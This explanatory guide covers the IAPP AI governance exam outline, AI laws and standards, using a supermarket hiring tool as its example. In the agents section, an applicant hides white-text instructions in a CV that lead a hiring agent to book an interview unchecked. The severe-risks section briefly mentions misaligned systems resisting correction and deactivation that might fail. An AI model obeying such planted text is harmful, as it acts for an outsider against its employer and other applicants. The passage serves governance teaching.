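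Unit tests check one component, such as the part that reads dates, and integration tests check that the components work together. Validation uses applications that the model hasn't seen. The team also tests performance, security and bias, and whether people can interpret the scores. Suppose the tool shortlists 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. The team needs to have decided beforehand how large a gap it would accept, because a team with a launch date is tempted to accept whatever gap it finds. The outline places the choice of metrics and thresholds in the design stage. The firm records the test results, any problems and how it fixed them.

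Before release, the firm checks that the tool is ready and writes a model card, a short document describing the model's purpose, test results and limitations. It also completes any conformity checks the law requires, gives customers instructions for use, and discloses technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the tool once it is on the market.

After the sale, the firm monitors the model, schedules updates and retraining, and runs periodic audits, red-teaming exercises and security tests. If applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, for instance, the scores may become too similar to be useful. The firm would log this as an incident and bring in engineers, lawyers and customer-support staff to find the cause, in this case data drift.

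### Domain IV: governing deployment and use

Before buying anything, the supermarket considers what it wants from the tool, whether it has suitable data and whether its store managers are ready to work with scores. It also compares types of model. A classic model might return only a number, while a generative one could write a summary of each applicant and include a qualification the applicant doesn't have.

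The supermarket then decides whether to run the model in the cloud, on its own servers or at the "edge", meaning on a local device such as a kiosk in the shop. It can use the model as it is or adapt it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the supermarket's own records, and retrieval-augmented generation means giving a generative model relevant text from chosen documents, such as job descriptions, before it produces an answer. If the supermarket fine-tuned the model, it would take on developer's tasks from Domain III, including checking its rights to the data and testing for bias again. The IAPP allows for this by treating development and deployment as sets of tasks that one organisation may carry out together.

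The supermarket also carries out and documents its own impact assessment, because the firm doesn't know who applies to the supermarket or how its managers will use the scores. If the managers reject everyone who scores below 60 without reading the application, a modest error in the model can lose someone a job.

The company must then identify the laws that apply to it and examine the vendor agreement. Useful questions include who pays if an applicant sues, whether the vendor may train on applicants' data, and whether the vendor must share its bias results. A company that deploys its own model has no vendor to share responsibility with, so the outline has a separate indicator on the extra obligations and liability.

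Once the tool is running, the supermarket trains its managers and watches the results. The outline fits this stage badly. It uses the same indicator on continuous monitoring, maintenance, updates and retraining in Domains III and IV, but a supermarket can't retrain a model that belongs to someone else. It can compare its own shortlists by sex or age, keep an incident log and complain to the vendor. To get anything more, such as the right to audit the model or a deadline for repairs, it needs a clause in the vendor agreement, so that agreement is more important than you'd expect from its single indicator.

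Secondary uses are easy to overlook. A manager who still has last year's scores might use them to decide whom to promote, although nobody has tested the tool for that. The supermarket can reduce the risk by restricting access to the scores and deleting them once it has filled the job. It also needs a communication plan for what to tell applicants and the press if something goes wrong.

Finally, the supermarket needs a written policy and working controls for deactivating the model or "localizing" it, which presumably means restricting or adapting it in particular places. The policy should name who may switch the tool off and what would trigger that decision, such as a court ruling or a sudden fall in the number of women on shortlists. It also has to cover how hiring would continue, because the supermarket will find the tool very hard to turn off if it has dismissed everyone who used to read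 applications.

### Severe risks from advanced AI

The 2025 outline mentions "misalignment with objectives" once, in I.A, as one of three examples of risks and harms. This is the closest it comes to mentioning the risk of an AI system acting against its developers' intentions.

The phrase could cover very different problems. The hiring tool would be misaligned if it learned to imitate past managers when its developers wanted it to find good workers. That would do real harm, but the firm can find the problem by testing and fix it by retraining. Many AI safety researchers worry about a more severe version, in which a highly capable system pursues a goal its developers never intended and resists correction. The outline doesn't mention loss of control, deception by AI systems or the use of AI to develop weapons. Its examples of reasons to deactivate a model are regulatory requirements and poor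 performance, and the indicator doesn't address the possibility that deactivation could fail.

Some indicators allow questions about catastrophic risk but don't require them. Red teaming and threat modelling can uncover dangerous capabilities, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which candidates must know, include duties on systemic risk. The indicator on risks and harms probably accounts for only one or two questions, and those could easily be about bias.

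This emphasis is reasonable for someone who oversees a supermarket's hiring software, but it is a serious gap for anyone who governs the development of the most capable models, since both earn the same credential.

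## The 2026 revision: more AI laws, updated standards and AI agents

The exam development board approved version 2.1 of the Body of Knowledge on 9 September 2025, for exams taken from 2 February 2026. The structure stayed the same, and most of what a candidate learned for the 2025 exam still applies. The biggest change is to II.C, which covered only the EU AI Act in 2025 and now covers AI-specific laws in general.

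| Subject | 2025 outline (2.0.1) | 2026 outline (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific law (II.C) | The EU AI Act | AI-specific laws, with South Korea's law and US federal and state laws named in Domain II |
| Questions on II.C (midpoint) | 6 | 7 |
| Standards (II.D) | Includes NIST's ARIA programme, ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Drops ARIA and adds ISO/IEC 42005 |
| Questions on II.D (midpoint) | 5 | 4 |
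| What Domains III and IV govern | The AI model | The AI system, sometimes "model and system" |
| Identifying the laws that apply | An indicator in III.A and another in IV.B | Neither |
| AI agents | No mention | Agentic architectures |
| Suppliers | Third-party policies and vendor agreements | More weight on third-party contracts |

The IAPP's web page *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* lists three changes: II.C now covers other AI legislation, the word "system" appears where applicable, and some indicators have new examples "for clarity". It omits everything the board removed, so a candidate who relied on it might keep studying ARIA. It also omits the question that moved from standards to AI-specific law. If the IAPP counts ISO/IEC 42005 and agentic architectures among the new examples, those examples do more than clarify, since both are new subjects to study.

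II.C has one extra question, but it now also covers South Korea's law and all of US AI law. Candidates will therefore probably see fewer questions on the EU AI Act than before, though it is still the largest of these subjects.

The board may have removed the two indicators on identifying applicable laws because Domain II already covers the laws themselves. But someone who knows what a law requires may still not notice that it applies to a tool the sales team calls a "productivity assistant". A case study can still test that skill, but the outline no longer lists it as a task.

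### From models to systems and agents

In the supermarket's hiring tool, the model scores each applicant. The system also includes the cut-off score, the software that reads the CVs and the screen that store managers see. If the supermarket raises the cut-off from 60 to 70, the model stays the same but fewer people get interviews. Under the old wording, an exam candidate could have overlooked that change.

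The IAPP's 2026 study guide uses "system" in the titles of all six competencies in Domains III and IV, but its summary of Domain III still refers to building and testing "AI models".

The new wording also suits AI agents. An agent is a system in which a model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as email or a database. Its architecture is how these parts fit together, including what information it stores and whether it passes tasks to other agents.

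Suppose the supermarket replaces its scoring tool with an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants and books interviews. One applicant hides an instruction in white text in a CV to book an interview at once. The old tool might have given that CV too high a score, but a manager would have seen it before anything happened, whereas the agent could book the interview before anyone checked. The supermarket therefore has to decide which actions need a person's approval, which records the agent can open and how staff can stop it halfway through a task.

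Most of these decisions fit indicators already in the 2025 outline, such as those on human oversight, security testing and deactivation, so candidates have a new technology to learn but few new governance tasks. EU lawmakers haven't settled how to classify agents either. In a July 2026 list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, they put "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies".

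### The EU AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems by how much harm their use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database.
- High risk. These systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. They include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.
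- Limited risk. The main duty is transparency. A chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, for example.
- Minimal risk. Most systems, such as spam filters, are here and have almost no duties under the Act.

A system's risk level depends mainly on its use, so the same language model could be minimal-risk when it summarises meeting notes and high-risk when it ranks job applicants. A listed use is exempt from the high-risk level if it poses no significant risk, such as a narrow procedural task. This exception never covers a system that profiles people, so the hiring tool is high-risk.

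The Act's duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. Importers and distributors mostly have to check that the provider has met its own duties. The outline's "developer" is close to the Act's "provider", but a company that sells another firm's software under its own brand is a provider even if it wrote no code.

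As the provider of the hiring tool, the software firm must manage risks throughout the tool's life, use suitable training data and keep technical documentation. It must design the tool to log events, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which it can carry out itself for hiring software. The supermarket, as deployer, must follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

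If the supermarket took a general chatbot and set it up to rank applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would then have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and components about the information and help they will give. The penalties for providers of high-risk systems and suppliers that fail to meet these requirements are recent, and they are a good reason for the outline's greater emphasis on third-party contracts.

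The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which depend more on the model than on its use. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

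The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

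The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, two months after the board approved the outline. The resulting European Union *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly delays the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
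| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the official European standards can presume it meets the corresponding requirements, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

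The high-risk delay could last much longer for some products. If the software firm sells its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover that tool only once the firm significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but those meant for a supermarket have no such deadline. Other duties keep their original dates. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

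Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus does not fix this. Even if that makes the Omnibus poor policy, it is convenient for exam candidates, because the outline's general wording still fits. The four risk levels, the provider and deployer roles and most of the high-risk duties remain.

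But "cosmetic" is too strong for some of the changes, and anyone who studied the Act before July has several details to relearn:

- AI literacy. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.
- Testing for bias. The Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data for this, under strict conditions. Deployers may now do so too. The supermarket could use data on applicants' ethnicity to check its shortlists if anonymised or synthetic data wouldn't work, but it would have to restrict access and delete the data afterwards.
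- Enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.
- Machinery. AI in machines now mostly falls under the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must amend to add equivalent safety requirements.
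- Fines. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized now also pay the lower maximum for most breaches. A company of this kind with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €3 million, where it previously risked €15 million.

The new ban also needs careful study because it covers more than "nudification" apps. A provider violates the ban if its general image generator makes such material in a foreseeable and reproducible way and the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place. A deployer violates it only by using a system for that purpose.

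An older practice question may therefore have an outdated answer. The outline doesn't mention start dates, but the answer to a question about AI literacy or banned practices could depend on which version of the Act the question's writer used. The amended Act is safer to learn, since the board said version 2 was meant to reflect current law.

### South Korea and the United States

The board included South Korea's AI Basic Act when the law was final but not yet in force. It took effect on 22 January 2026, eleven days before the new outline. The law regulates "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI and label generated content. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have extra safety duties, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative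 in the country.

Like the EU AI Act, the Korean law emphasises risky uses, but it has no comparable list of banned practices. Its fines are also much smaller, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

US law is harder to study because the outline's wording is so broad. Congress had passed no general AI statute when the board approved the outline. A narrower federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

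The states have done more. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. California's SB 53, which the governor signed 20 days after the board approved the outline, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state. This law and the EU's rules on systemic risk let the exam cover severe risks that the rest of the outline barely mentions.

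Colorado's AI act is the clearest example of a law that candidates had to relearn, because the state replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The outline didn't need correcting, since the words "state laws" cover both versions. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

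General wording therefore helps keep the outline from going out of date, but candidates can't tell from "state laws" whether to study Illinois, California, Colorado or a dozen others. The exam has about seven questions on all AI-specific law, so it makes sense to learn what the main state laws have in common, such as notice to the people affected, and leave their details for last.

### Standards and frameworks

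The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It groups the work into four functions:

- Govern means setting up policies, responsibilities and a culture in which people take risks seriously. It supports the other three. The supermarket would decide who can approve a hiring tool and who can stop one.
- Map means understanding the context. The supermarket would work out who applies for its jobs, what the tool is for and whom it might harm. This should give it enough information to decide whether to go ahead at all.
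- Measure means analysing and tracking the risks, with numbers where possible. The supermarket would compare shortlisting rates for men and women and ask managers where the scores seem wrong.
- Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first, acting on them and preparing for incidents. The supermarket might stop using the tool for one type of job until the vendor fixes it.

Teams repeat the functions as needed. For example, they may return to mapping after a new complaint. Each function has categories and subcategories, and NIST's Playbook suggests actions for them. Neither the framework nor the Playbook is a checklist, and NIST doesn't certify organisations against the framework.

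In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Such edits would affect what organisations look for when they map and measure harms, but candidates could still use the framework's four functions as they learned them.

Of the three ISO/IEC standards, ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI concepts and terms, so that people in different organisations mean the same thing by "AI system". ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, checks and improvements an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society.

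Organisations can be certified only against 42001, because the other two contain terms and guidance rather than requirements. An outside auditor checks the organisation's management system, so a certificate shows that the software firm has a process for finding and correcting problems, but not that the hiring tool is fair.

Adding 42005 was a sensible choice. Organisations that follow 42001 must already assess the impact of their AI systems, and 42005 explains when to do an assessment, what to record and who should take part. It also supports the indicators on impact assessments in Domains III and IV, whereas ARIA was a research programme that few candidates would use at work.

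A 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act. The European standards bodies published a separate quality management standard for the Act in October 2026. General-purpose models have no such standard yet. The Commission points their providers to a code of practice, but the European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

### The textbook, the Skills Framework and the next edition

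The IAPP published its official AIGP textbook, *AI Governance: From Strategy to Execution*, in 2026. The book has 388 pages and 45 chapter authors, led by Kevin Fumai, and costs $95, or $85 for members. Its topics follow the outline fairly closely, but the IAPP also lists cybersecurity threats and "agents and emerging technologies" as separate subjects, so readers get more on agents than the outline offers. The book's account of EU and US law is worth checking against the current texts, which may have been amended since it was printed.

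The AI Governance Skills Framework, from September 2026, describes how organisations divide AI governance work among many people, whereas the exam outline sets out what one professional should know. Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, drew on the association's surveys from 2023 to 2026, outside research, and public job advertisements collected between January and July 2026. The framework's template was the EU cybersecurity agency's description of cybersecurity jobs.

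The framework sorts AI governance into eight types of work. The table matches each to the closest part of the exam outline.

| Type of work | Closest part of the outline |
|---|---|
| Policy | I.C, on policies for the AI life cycle |
| Governance | I.B, on roles, training and cooperation between teams |
| Technical | III.B and III.C, on data, testing and maintenance |
| Product | III.A and IV.A, on what a system is for and whether to deploy it |
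| Ethics | I.A, on harms and the principles of responsible AI |
| Risk | III.A and IV.B, on risks and impact assessments |
| Legal | Most of Domain II |
| Assurance | III.C and IV.C, on audits and other periodic checks |

Legal work takes up most of one domain and about a fifth of the scored questions. Assurance, which means checking a system and giving others justified confidence in it, has the weakest coverage. The outline mentions audits only as an example of a periodic activity, although some people audit AI systems full time.

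The framework still gives some support for testing every candidate on a broad range of topics. Casovan reports that product, legal, engineering and policy teams have overlapping responsibilities, and that they duplicate work or work toward conflicting goals when nobody defines who does what. A lawyer who knows why engineers worry about data drift is easier to work with. The evidence is limited because job advertisements show what employers say they want, which may not match what staff do. Casovan hopes to link the profiles to an established skills standard or to education opportunities, but thinks the job market must mature first.

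The exam development board could use the eight types when it next revises the outline. No notice of a 2027 edition had turned up by 6 December 2026. Under the IAPP's 90-day notice rule, an edition announced now could not take effect before March, so people taking the exam in January or February should prepare from version 2.1.
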